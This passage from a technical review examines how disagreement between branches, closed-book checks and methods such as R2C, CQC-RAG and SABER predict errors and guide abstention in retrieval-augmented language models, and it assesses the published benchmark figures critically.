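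Their formula also covers unanimous verdicts. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 90% of the time. If all three jurors vote guilty, the defendant is 69.9% likely to be guilty, and more guilty votes can't raise that above 70%. If each juror were instead independently right about the defendant's guilt 90% of the time, three guilty votes would make guilt 99.9% likely.

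Every juror in this model has to vote, whereas a language model can reply that the passages do not contain the answer. The more reliably it does so, the less often branches will agree on a wrong answer after a retrieval miss. But the *DeclineCraft* results suggest that models often fail to give this reply.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Using a different language model for each branch might make their errors more independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what correlation does to a vote. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is, the variance of the share of voters who are right is

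p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The variance of the average vote falls to zero as N grows if the voters are uncorrelated, but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if they have a positive correlation ρ. The average of N correlated votes has the same variance as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the formula, no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 4.8. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. This shortfall was stable across tasks, prompts and temperature settings, which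 control how random a model's output is.

ρ doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match, though, and this matters for abstention. In the worked example with a shared search, ρ is 0.73 whether the model gives the tempting wrong answer 90% or 50% of the time. But when all three branches agree, their answer is right 70% of the time in the first case and 93.2% in the second.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results for 71 models from the Helm leaderboard and 349 from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 12.7%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared wrong answers more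 often. More accurate models did too, even after adjusting for those shared features.

Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer when models often give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and err independently. If their answers match in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the answers they agree on are right 87% of the time. If their answers match in 60% of those cases, that falls to 79%. It would fall further if the models also tended to fail on the same questions.

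*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement on wrong answers in multiple-choice legal questions, where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the models was right for 98.4% of questions. The experiment tested voting only as a way to choose answers, so it doesn't show whether the size of the majority would have been a good guide to when to abstain.

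Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since they offer only a few wrong answers and some of these may be designed to tempt people. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Too Consistent to Detect*) had models answer questions in their own words, without retrieval. They compared each model's main answer with 15 further samples and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 matched, which makes it a silent error in Julka's terms. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

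This 9.6% is not directly comparable with the 60% in Kim and colleagues' results, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. Llama, the larger model, may have answered many of Qwen's questions correctly. A system that compares branches also benefits from those questions, because a correct second answer exposes the error. A second model therefore seems worth adding, even if it is far from independent of the first.

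Sampling the same model repeatedly looks less promising. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, where the samples agree on a wrong answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but the self-consistent errors with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. That drop follows largely from the definition, since semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples. The AUROC can fall below chance because some right answers vary between samples and so look more uncertain than the self-consistent errors.

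### Axioms for uncertainty when a model receives documents

Adding documents to a prompt can make a model's answers more uniform, whether or not the documents help. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change from a closed-book answer to an answer with documents. The axioms assume that the documents are correct and do not contradict one another on the question.

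| Axiom | Answer with documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as before | Support it | Fall |
| 2 | Same as before | Contradict it | Rise |
| 3 | Changed | Support the new answer and contradict the old one | Fall |
| 4 | Changed | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise |
| 5 | Same as before | Have no bearing on it | Stay about the same |

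They tested seven uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, drawing ten responses per question. The scores generally satisfied axioms 1 and 3, where uncertainty should fall, and mostly broke axioms 2 and 4, where it should rise. For example, one score, a smoothed count of the groups of equivalent answers, should have risen when Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer before and after a BM25 search on PopQA, but it fell from 2.45 to 1.34 on average. Results for axiom 5 were mixed. With Mistral, all seven scores satisfied it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

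Irrelevant documents also lowered uncertainty. On PopQA, Mistral's ten responses formed an average of 4.18 groups without documents, by the smoothed count, and 1.08 with either relevant documents or documents chosen to be irrelevant. Mistral was as consistent with irrelevant documents as with relevant ones, which is the condition that made agreement useless in the worked example. Llama 2 averaged 4.25 groups without documents, 2.28 with irrelevant ones and 1.17 with relevant ones, so its disagreement still carried some information about whether the evidence was there.

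In the main version of their tests of axioms 2 and 4, Soudani and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the documents contradicted any answer that differed from the known correct one. This assumption can fail after a retrieval miss, because the passages may have no bearing on the answer, in which case axiom 5 applies instead. A second version used an entailment model to check the documents and gave similar results, but it counted neutral passages as support. With a hand-picked relevant document, where the assumption is safest, uncertainty on PopQA still fell under axiom 2, but none of the seven drops was statistically significant. The evidence against the scores is stronger under axiom 4, where five of the seven fell significantly even with the relevant document.

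The paper also proposes a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by k₄ − α, where

α = k₁ × (match between the closed-book answer and the answer with documents) + k₂ × (support for the closed-book answer) + k₃ × (support for the answer with documents)

Each match or support score runs from 0 to 1. The best version measured support with MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a text, and set k₁ and k₂ to 0.05, k₃ to 0.90 and k₄ to 1.20. When the answer stays the same, full support from the documents makes α 1 and cuts the uncertainty to a fifth of its original value, while no support makes α 0.05 and raises the uncertainty by 15%.

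This correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-open (questions from Google searches), from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. Most of the gain probably comes from the evidence check, because it has nearly all the weight. The share of cases that satisfied axiom 2 stayed at about a third on NQ-open and PopQA.

The correction also has little effect on silent errors when the original score is based only on disagreement, because it multiplies that score. If all branches agree, the entropy over their answer groups is zero, and the corrected entropy is still zero even when the documents contradict the answer. To catch these errors, a system has to add the result of the evidence check to the disagreement score or apply it as a separate test.

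## Benchmark experiments in which branches search or reason differently

If the reasoning in the previous section is right, disagreement should predict errors better when branches search for different evidence than when they use the same evidence. Soudani and colleagues test this most directly. Their method, Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), changes one step of a multi-step search at a time.

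### Changing one step of a search

At each step, the model in these systems writes some brief reasoning and a search query. After the system produces its main answer, R2C creates ten more runs that branch off from the first. In each branch, it applies one of three randomly chosen changes at one step, then lets the system continue as usual to a new final answer.

*Query paraphrasing* rewords the search query at a randomly chosen step but keeps the model's reasoning. If the answer depended on how the query happened to be worded, the new search may lead to a different one.

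*Critical rethinking*, also applied at a random step, makes the model reject everything it has found as unhelpful or misleading, even if the passages were good, and write a completely new query. If the original answer was well supported, the new search should lead back to it.

*Answer validation* always comes after the final answer. The model summarises the retrieved passages, then checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question. If the answer fails, the system searches again. About a third of the runs therefore include a kind of evidence check, so R2C is not purely a measure of disagreement.

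The confidence score, which Soudani and colleagues call majority voting, is the share of the ten runs that match the main answer.

They tested R2C on 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. PopQA questions ask for a single fact, while questions in the other two datasets take several steps to answer. The five systems were Self-Ask, ReAct and Search-o1, which rely on prompts, and ReSearch and Search-R1, whose developers trained the model to use a search engine. All five used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, reading three passages per search.

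The table compares R2C with three other ways of making ten further runs. The scores are averages over the five systems and three datasets.

| Where the further runs begin | Different documents retrieved per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After the last search, keeping all the documents | 5.8 | 0.706 |
| From the beginning | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| At a random step of the main run | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| At a changed step (R2C) | 24.7 | 0.820 |

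The more documents the runs retrieved between them, the better their disagreement predicted errors. This fits the theory but does not prove that the extra documents caused the improvement, because R2C also gives the model new instructions. Soudani and colleagues also compared using one kind of change at a time with mixing all three. Answer validation alone worked best for Self-Ask. With Search-R1, mixing the three worked best on PopQA, and query paraphrasing was slightly better on HotpotQA.

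The strongest competitor was a score obtained by asking the model whether its own answer is true, rather than one of these sampling methods. It averaged 0.767, a little over 5 points below R2C. R2C scored highest in 14 of the 15 pairings of system and dataset, the exception being Self-Ask on MuSiQue.

R2C also had the highest average AUROC with two other models, tested on the three systems that need no special training. With Gemma 2 9B it averaged 0.809, against 0.772 for restarting at a random step, and with GPT-4o-mini it averaged 0.835, against 0.742. Some of the GPT-4o-mini figures are based on very few correct answers. Self-Ask, for example, got only 2% of the MuSiQue questions right with that model, so its AUROC there depends on how the score ranked ten correct answers.

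### What the abstention threshold achieved

Soudani and colleagues also tested abstention directly. They set the threshold at 0.9, or nine matching runs out of ten, because it worked best for every method on separate validation questions. R2C averaged 80.3% AbstainAccuracy, compared with 75.4% for the next best method, restarting at a random step. Its AbstainF1 was 85.8%, compared with 80.8%.

These gains of about 5 points look less impressive when compared with refusing every question. The five systems were right on only 28% of questions on average, so always refusing would score 72.0% on AbstainAccuracy and 83.2% on AbstainF1. R2C's AbstainF1 was only 2.6 points higher than that, and the runner-up's was lower.

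Coverage and selective accuracy are easier to interpret. Soudani and colleagues do not report them at this threshold, but one can calculate them from a system's plain accuracy and its two abstention scores, which together determine how many right and wrong answers it gave and withheld. The table shows the results for Search-R1, the most accurate of the five systems.

| Dataset | Accuracy with no abstention | R2C: coverage | R2C: selective accuracy | Random restart: coverage | Random restart: selective accuracy |
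|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 41.6% | 38.6% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| HotpotQA | 41.4% | 40.0% | 68.5% | 50.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue | 16.0% | 11.2% | 51.8% | 18.6% | 40.9% |

Abstention helped. On PopQA, for example, the system answered 193 questions, 143 of them correctly, although it withheld 65 correct answers. R2C answered fewer questions than the random restart at the same threshold, which explains part of its higher selective accuracy. But R2C also ranked its answers better. Its selective accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 47.2%, compared with 43.8% for the random restart.

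On MuSiQue, almost half of the answers supported by at least nine of ten runs were marked wrong. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because the scoring required an exact match with a listed answer and would have rejected some correct answers worded differently. Even so, an operator who treated 90% agreement as 90% confidence would greatly overestimate the system's accuracy.

R2C needs fewer runs than the methods it beat. With three further runs, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77, roughly what restarting from the beginning or at a random step achieved with ten, and it generated about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 1,700. The advantage was clear on the multi-step datasets, but on PopQA three of the five systems showed little difference between methods when the number of generated tokens was equal. These token counts exclude the searches and the passages the model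 has to read. The runs are independent, so a system with enough hardware can do them in parallel, which adds about as much waiting time as one extra answer.

### Rewording the question over a fixed set of passages

*CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) also rewords the question but searches only once. A language model writes four paraphrases, which must keep every name and date. A reranker, a model that scores passages against a query, then sorts the same retrieved passages separately for the original question and each paraphrase. Each of the five branches answers from the top five or ten passages in its own ordering and must quote a supporting sentence.

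A second language model rates each answer. It receives the answer, the quoted sentence and one wording of the question, and gives a probability that the answer is valid. It repeats this for all five wordings. If μ is the mean of the five probabilities, the answer's score is

μ − 0.5 × μ × variance

The variance term penalises answers whose rating changes with the wording of the question. Sun and colleagues expect a correct answer to keep a high rating when the question is reworded, and an answer based on a misleading passage to get a lower one. The system returns the answer with the highest score and never abstains, so the experiment tests only how well it chooses an answer.

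The penalty is very small. If an answer gets four ratings of 0.9 and one of 0.4, its mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.04, so the penalty is 0.016. No set of ratings can produce a penalty above 0.074. The mean must therefore determine most choices, and no published comparison tests the effect of removing only the penalty. The variance also differs from disagreement between branches, because it measures how much the ratings of one answer vary and does not compare the branches' answers.

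With Qwen3-8B writing the answers, the method got 59.7% right on TriviaQA, 46.9% on PopQA, 32.6% on MuSiQue and 52.5% on HotpotQA. DMQR-RAG, which searches with several rewordings and puts all the results into one prompt, got 54.9%, 46.5%, 23.5% and 54.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that DMQR-RAG did better on HotpotQA because many of those questions depend on matching document titles, which their own method's paraphrases hardly affect.

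They also compared rules for choosing among the same candidate answers. Majority vote was right on 58.2% of TriviaQA questions and 27.0% of MuSiQue questions, while choosing by their score was right on 60.4% and 32.9%. So the ratings added information beyond the number of matching answers, especially on MuSiQue's multi-step questions.

Rewording contributed little to this. When Sun and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with repeated sampling from one prompt, accuracy fell by only about half a point on both TriviaQA and MuSiQue. When they dropped the requirement to quote evidence, accuracy fell by 15.9 points on TriviaQA and 8.6 on MuSiQue. Rewording probably had little effect because the paraphrases could only rearrange passages that the single search had already found.

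### Comparing which tables a system selects

In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, the disagreement concerns evidence instead of answers. The system, built on Qwen2.5-14B, summarises information from two biomedical databases, a public cancer database with 45 tables and a company's internal database with more than 2,000. It attempts each task five times, choosing which tables to query.

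For each table that at least one run used, let p be the share of runs that used it. The table's score is its entropy in bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if every run used the table and 1 if half of them did. The average over tables is the *retrieval uncertainty*. For example, if all five runs use tables X and Y and three also use Z, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.97, and the average is 0.32.

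The measure can fall when the runs disagree more. If three runs use only table X and two use only table Y, the average is 0.97. If each of the five runs uses a different table, each table's share is 0.2 and the average falls to 0.72. A threshold on this score could thus make the system abstain in the first case and answer in the second, even though the runs disagree completely in the second. The average pairwise overlap between the runs' tables would avoid this.

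The system adds retrieval uncertainty to a score for the summary and abstains if the total is too high. The summary score combines word probabilities with the similarity of the five summaries. On the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than a random order and 1 is perfect, disagreement over tables scored 0.28 on the public database and 0.38 on the internal one, compared with 0.45 and 0.47 for the summary score. Disagreement over tables therefore predicted errors to some extent, but less well than uncertainty about the text.

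Filtering raised the share of correct claims in the summaries from 82% to 94% on the public database and from 84% to 90% on the internal one. The filter used both scores, so these gains do not show what table selection contributed. The evaluation had only 20 tasks per database, and it scored claims in summaries instead of answers to questions.

Its coverage figures contradict its rule of abstaining above a threshold, since raising the threshold should make the system answer more often. Instead, as the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.8, coverage on the internal database fell from 95% to 70% and 40%, while the share of useful claims rose from 72% to 78% and 85%. The figures do suggest that summaries were more useful when the system answered fewer tasks, but an operator could not use them to choose a threshold.

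### Breaking the question into steps without searching

Branches can also differ in how they reason. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares three ways of posing a multi-step question, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. *Direct* prompting asks only the question. *Assistive* prompting adds a list of steps (name the founding members, find their capitals, pick the northernmost) for the model to work through in one reply. *Incremental* prompting asks for each step in a separate call and inserts each answer into the next call, without showing the model the full question. The model uses no documents, so all three are closed-book branches.

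The experiment covered nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets. The system abstained if the direct answer and the step-by-step answer differed in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the steps, and the researchers checked them all by hand so that faulty steps could not cause disagreement. They also turned off random sampling for every model except GPT-5.1, where it cannot be turned off.

The table gives unweighted averages over the six datasets for three models of different sizes. The last column shows results for a simpler method that asks the model whether it is sure of its answer.

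| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with Assistive steps | AUROC, Direct against Assistive | AUROC, Direct against Incremental | AUROC, "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 points | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Breaking the question into steps barely improved GPT-5.1's accuracy, but disagreement between its two answers still helped to identify errors. The two Gemini models in the study also gained little from the steps. Repeatedly sampling the direct prompt was much less useful than changing the prompt. The answers flagged by repeated sampling were usually wrong, but it missed most of the errors.

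The researchers also conclude that agreement becomes a better signal as models get larger. They base this on a *reliability multiplier*, which is the number of correct direct answers that the step-by-step answer matched divided by the number that it contradicted. This ratio was between 0.5 and 6.5 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reached 50.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset.

But the ratio leaves out wrong answers. A model that gives the same answer both ways 95% of the time, whether right or wrong, has a multiplier of 19 even though its disagreements don't help identify wrong answers. AUROC accounts for wrong answers, and in the table it is highest for the 70-billion-parameter model and lowest for GPT-5.1. These results support using the signal with strong models, but they don't show that the signal improves with model size.

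On CRAG, one of the six datasets, the rule missed most of GPT-5.1's wrong answers because the model gave the same wrong answer both ways. The multiplier of 12.4 means that the rule kept about 93% of the right answers. For a rule that simply answers or declines, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers it keeps and the share of wrong answers it declines, so the AUROC of 0.67 implies that the rule declined only about 41% of the wrong ones. Asking the model whether it was sure did better on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.74.

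Using this rule in practice would be harder than the experiment suggests. The smaller models often cannot write reliable steps, so a system that uses one of them would need a stronger model or a person to supply the steps. Abstaining also discards correct answers when the steps help a lot. Llama 3.3 70B answered 45.5% of the questions in one dataset correctly when asked directly and 72.3% with Assistive steps. The step-by-step branch was therefore right and the direct branch wrong on at least a quarter of the questions, and a system following the rule would abstain on all of them.

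### Separating conflict from missing knowledge

Two branches that both reply "I don't know" agree, so a rule based only on disagreement would accept that reply as a confident answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) handle this case separately in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*. Their method, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention, also works without documents. Its branches consider the question from different angles, called aspects.

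One example is the question of who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is. Several models answer "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel. If the prompt sets a historical context, a model may instead name real bell ringers, which shows that the question has no single answer. One instance of the model proposes aspects like this historical context, another criticises them, and the two settle on a weight for each. For a question about who invented the light bulb, they chose official filings, patent disputes and commercial patents.

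Within each aspect, the model writes several chains of reasoning and samples answers from them. The system uses the probabilities of these answers to estimate how much to trust the aspect. It then turns each aspect's best answer into a vector and computes a weighted average direction. Finally, it computes the average angle between the answers and that direction. For two equally weighted answers, this angle is 0° if their vectors are the same and 45° if they are perpendicular.

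The system declines to answer because of *conflict* if this angle is above a threshold, or because of *insufficient knowledge* if the average direction is close to the vector for replies such as "I don't know". Otherwise it combines the answers, giving more weight to the aspects it rates as more reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-NeMo 12B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 with the method handled 96.4% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for the best competing method. The lead was much smaller on AVeriTeC, a set of claims for fact-checking, at 38.5% to 37.2%. On a set of academic questions, the method scored 52.2%, behind the 63.2% of a method that uses several cooperating models.

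The aspects account for only part of the gain on TruthfulQA. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the reasoning instead of treating each aspect as a separate branch, the system still handled 77.4% of the unanswerable questions correctly, about halfway between the best competitor and the full method. In these tests, a refusal counts as correct only if the dataset labels the question unanswerable, so refusing an answerable question is a mistake even if the model would have answered it wrongly.

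AVeriTeC labels some claims as having conflicting evidence and others as having too little, so the researchers could check whether the system gave the right reason for abstaining. The system attributed 14.3% of the conflicting cases to insufficient knowledge and 18.7% of the insufficient cases to conflict. These rates cover only the claims on which it correctly abstained, fewer than half of those it should have declined. The researchers suggest that small differences between estimates can look like real disagreement. Some mismatch is also to be expected because the labels describe the evidence that fact-checkers found, whereas the branches drew on the model's memory.

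### Comparing the designs

The five experiments varied different parts of the process, and each left something that all its branches shared.

| Experiment | What varied between branches | What the branches shared | Models | Abstention tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues | One search query, or a check of the answer | Document collection and search engine | Mostly 7B; also 9B and GPT-4o-mini | Yes |
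| Sun and colleagues | Wording of the question and order of passages | Results of a single search | 8B, with a 7B model to rate answers | No |
| *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* | Tables selected | Database | 14B | Yes, for summaries |
| *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* | Division of the question into steps | The model's memory | 7B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
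| Nguyen and colleagues | Aspect of the question | The model's memory | 12B to GPT-4.1 | Yes, against labels of answerability |

The three experiments with retrieval mainly used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the two that included much stronger models used no retrieval. It is therefore unclear whether disagreement between searches is as informative with a strong model. The GPT-5.1 results give some reason for caution, since a model that repeats the same errors when answering from memory may also misread documents the same way each time.

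There are no separate results for any of the three retrieval experiments showing how the score performed when every branch missed the evidence. In Sun and colleagues' system, every branch misses it whenever the single search does, because rewording cannot add a passage. For MuSiQue and HotpotQA, they built the collection from passages supplied with the questions, including the supporting ones, so the evidence was available to the search. In the database experiment, five runs that all chose the same wrong tables would have a retrieval uncertainty of zero.

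R2C has the best chance of recovering from a retrieval miss, because it sends new queries to the search engine and can prompt the model to discard what it has found. But on MuSiQue it still let through 27 wrong answers from Search-R1, each supported by at least nine of ten runs. Some of these may be shared retrieval misses, while in others the runs may have found the right passages and all misread them. The published scores do not distinguish the two.

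## Experiments that compare an answer from memory with an answer from documents

When every search misses the evidence, rewording the query does not help, but a closed-book branch might, because it does not depend on the retriever. In this branch, the model answers the same question without the retrieved passages, and the system compares that answer with the one the model gives with them. The two branches are still not independent, because the same model produces both answers and may have learned a false claim from the same kind of text that the retriever returns.

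If the answer from memory matches the answer from documents, both are right or both are wrong. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. For example, a model may answer from memory with the former head of a company, while the retrieved page names the current one. The system should then give the name on the page instead of abstaining. But if the page is about another company with a similar name, the answer from memory may be the right one.

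How often each outcome occurs depends heavily on the passages. *Trust or Abstain?* used five datasets built to study conflicts between memory and documents, in which many passages support a wrong answer. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions from the passages, so a search that finds the right passage also finds the answer. Both papers tested Qwen2.5-7B, but Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on their documents. The table shows how often each outcome occurred, calculated from the published figures.

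| Outcome | Do the answers match? | Conflict datasets | Questions written from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | 13% | 6% |
| Only the answer from documents right | No | 36% | 79% |
| Only the answer from memory right | No | 10% | 0.3% |
| Neither right | Sometimes | 41% | 15% |

A system that answered only when the two answers matched would decline 46% of the questions in the conflict datasets, and 80% of the questions written from the passages, even though one branch had the right answer. In the second group, retrieval had nearly always supplied something the model did not know. The system would also give a wrong answer whenever both branches made the same mistake. Neither paper reports how often that happened, but it is likely in one of the conflict datasets, because its passages support wrong answers that a language model had already given.

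### SABER: scoring each branch separately

*Trust or Abstain?* proposes SABER, a method that estimates how likely each answer is to be right rather than checking whether the answers match.

SABER first gives the language model the question alone and reads the model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes internally, at one fixed layer. This state should carry some information about how well the model has learned the subject. The model then writes three chains of reasoning from memory, with an instruction to assume that its own knowledge is correct, and three from the document, with an instruction to assume that the document is reliable. SABER feeds each chain back to the model with a prompt to judge whether the reasoning is factually reliable. It reads the hidden states over the text of the reasoning, rather than a yes-or-no reply, and averages them over the three chains from each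 source.

Two small neural networks receive the results from both branches. One estimates the probability that the answer from memory is right, and the other does the same for the answer from documents. Only these two networks need training. SABER gives the answer with the higher probability if that probability reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. Otherwise, it abstains.

The researchers ran each of four models on about 69,000 question-passage pairs and recorded whether the model answered correctly from memory and whether it did so with the passage. They trained SABER on 80% of the pairs and tested it on 10%, with no question appearing in both sets. The table compares SABER with Implicit-SCR, the strongest competitor on every model. Implicit-SCR prompts the model with a warning that the document may be unreliable and permission to reply "I don't know".

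| Model | SABER: coverage | SABER: selective accuracy | Implicit-SCR: coverage | Implicit-SCR: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 83.8% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5% | 87.1% | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.6% | 82.8% | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.0% | 83.0% | 73.0% | 55.2% |

Lower coverage explains only part of the difference on three of the models. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, SABER answered about as many questions as Implicit-SCR and got 14% of them wrong, compared with 29% for Implicit-SCR.

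SABER averaged 0.43 per question with Qwen2.5 7B on the paper's scale, which runs from −1 for a wrong answer to +1 for a right one. The shares in the first table imply that a system that answered only when the branches matched would average at most 0.13, and one that always followed the document would average −0.03. On these datasets, estimating which branch is right therefore yields a much higher score than only checking whether the branches differ.

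A simpler rule is to choose the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, this rule picked the right answer for 87% to 94% of the questions that only the document branch got right, depending on the dataset, but for only 35% to 61% of those that only the memory branch got right. The rule probably favours documents because even irrelevant passages can make a model more certain, as the tests of the uncertainty axioms showed. When SABER had to answer every question, it was more balanced, picking the right answer for 67% to 97% of the first group and 65% to 99% of the second.

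The comparison favours SABER because it was trained on about 55,000 labelled pairs from the same datasets, while Implicit-SCR used none. The abstention test also left out the two fine-tuned methods that the paper compares against in its other experiments, including one that trains a model to say "I don't know".

SABER did not always transfer to new material. When it was retrained with one dataset left out and tested on that dataset, again without abstention, its accuracy often fell by only a few points. But on ConflictBank, which contains long synthetic passages, its accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.7% to 54.3%, while simply following the document would have scored 69.4%. SABER did worse than that rule on ConflictBank with all four models, so an operator whose documents differ from the training data might be better off without it.

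The datasets supplied the passages, so these results do not show how SABER performs with live retrieval. They also do not show whether directly comparing the two answers would improve SABER's estimates, a question relevant to methods that combine signals, such as BalanceRAG.

### A second pass from memory when the passages mislead

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used the closed-book answer as a check and trained nothing. The experiment covered three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages, in four versions:

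- *Supportive*: all five passages contain evidence for the answer, with repeats where necessary.
- *Degraded*: three passages contain evidence, and two are search results without the answer.
- *Missing*: all five are search results without the answer.
- *Misleading*: one passage originally contained the answer but now gives a false one, and the other four lack the answer.

In one misleading passage, for example, Jaime Jarrín takes office as president of India instead of Ram Nath Kovind. Only 532 questions allowed a clean substitution like this. The system should answer in the supportive and degraded versions and abstain in the other two.

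Three of the five policies used a single pass. One told the model to answer from the passages alone and gave no guidance on abstaining. Another added an instruction to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and the third also asked the model to first reason about whether they did.

The other two policies started from the answer given under the plain abstention instruction, then ran a second, closed-book pass without the passages. Both abstained if the first pass had abstained, and both kept the first answer if the closed-book pass abstained or reported a confidence below 50 out of 100. In the remaining cases, the *answer comparison* kept the first answer only if the two answers shared most of their words. The *passage check* abstained if an entailment model found that any passage contradicted the closed-book answer.

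The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. The last two columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain abstention instruction, which is why that policy has a zero.

| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Right answers withheld, supportive | Declined, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
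| Abstention instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Instruction to reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Answer comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Passage check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

The models usually abstained when the passages lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, Llama with no guidance answered 3.0% of questions in that case, but 82.7% when the passages were misleading. The abstention instruction lowered these rates to 0% and 74.3%. Under that instruction, the model checks whether the passages contain enough information, and a misleading passage appears to. Across the models, 63% of the answers given to misleading passages under this instruction repeated the planted falsehood, and 3% were right.

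The second pass from memory sharply cut Llama's answer rate on the misleading Natural Questions passages, to 10.4% with the answer comparison and 7.4% with the passage check. But relative to the abstention instruction, the answer comparison removed about 58% of the answers to supportive passages, almost as large a share as the roughly 68% it removed for misleading ones.

The model's memory was too poor to serve as a check. On the questions with a misleading version, the closed-book pass gave the right answer only 12% of the time. When it did answer, it reported an average confidence of 91, so the cutoff at 50 almost never screened out a wrong answer. Many of the conflicts on supportive passages therefore arose because the passage had led the model to correct a wrong answer from memory.

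On supportive passages, answers that agreed with the model's memory were still more often correct. Setiawan does not report selective accuracy for these passages, but it can be calculated from the published rates for each model. On Natural Questions, about 60% of Llama's answers under the abstention instruction exactly matched a listed answer, compared with about 80% of those that passed the answer comparison. For Qwen, the figures were 55% and 70%. The comparison also reduced coverage from about 90% to 25% for Llama and 18% for Qwen.

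On HotpotQA, the accuracy of both models stayed about the same with the comparison, between 61% and 64%, possibly because answers to multi-step questions can vary more in wording, which makes matching on shared words less reliable. The passage check kept more answers than the comparison but did not improve their accuracy on either dataset.

To measure how often the passage check withheld right answers because Llama had recalled a wrong one, Setiawan replaced Llama's closed-book answers on Natural Questions with the known right answers, which a real system would not have. The check then withheld 1.1% of right answers on supportive passages instead of 30.5%, and its answer rate on misleading passages barely changed. It still declined to answer 58.3% of the time on degraded passages. The entailment model may have wrongly labeled passages on related topics as contradictions, but Setiawan did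 not inspect them.

Some wrong answers passed both checks. With the passage check, Llama still answered a few questions that came with misleading Natural Questions passages, and all of those answers were wrong. Setiawan attributes this to cases in which the model's memory and the altered passage gave the same wrong answer. But a randomly chosen replacement name should rarely match what a model remembers, so some of these answers may have passed because the closed-book pass abstained. Abstentions certainly limited the answer comparison for Phi on HotpotQA. Phi's closed-book pass abstained on 95% of questions, and the comparison lowered its answer rate on misleading passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

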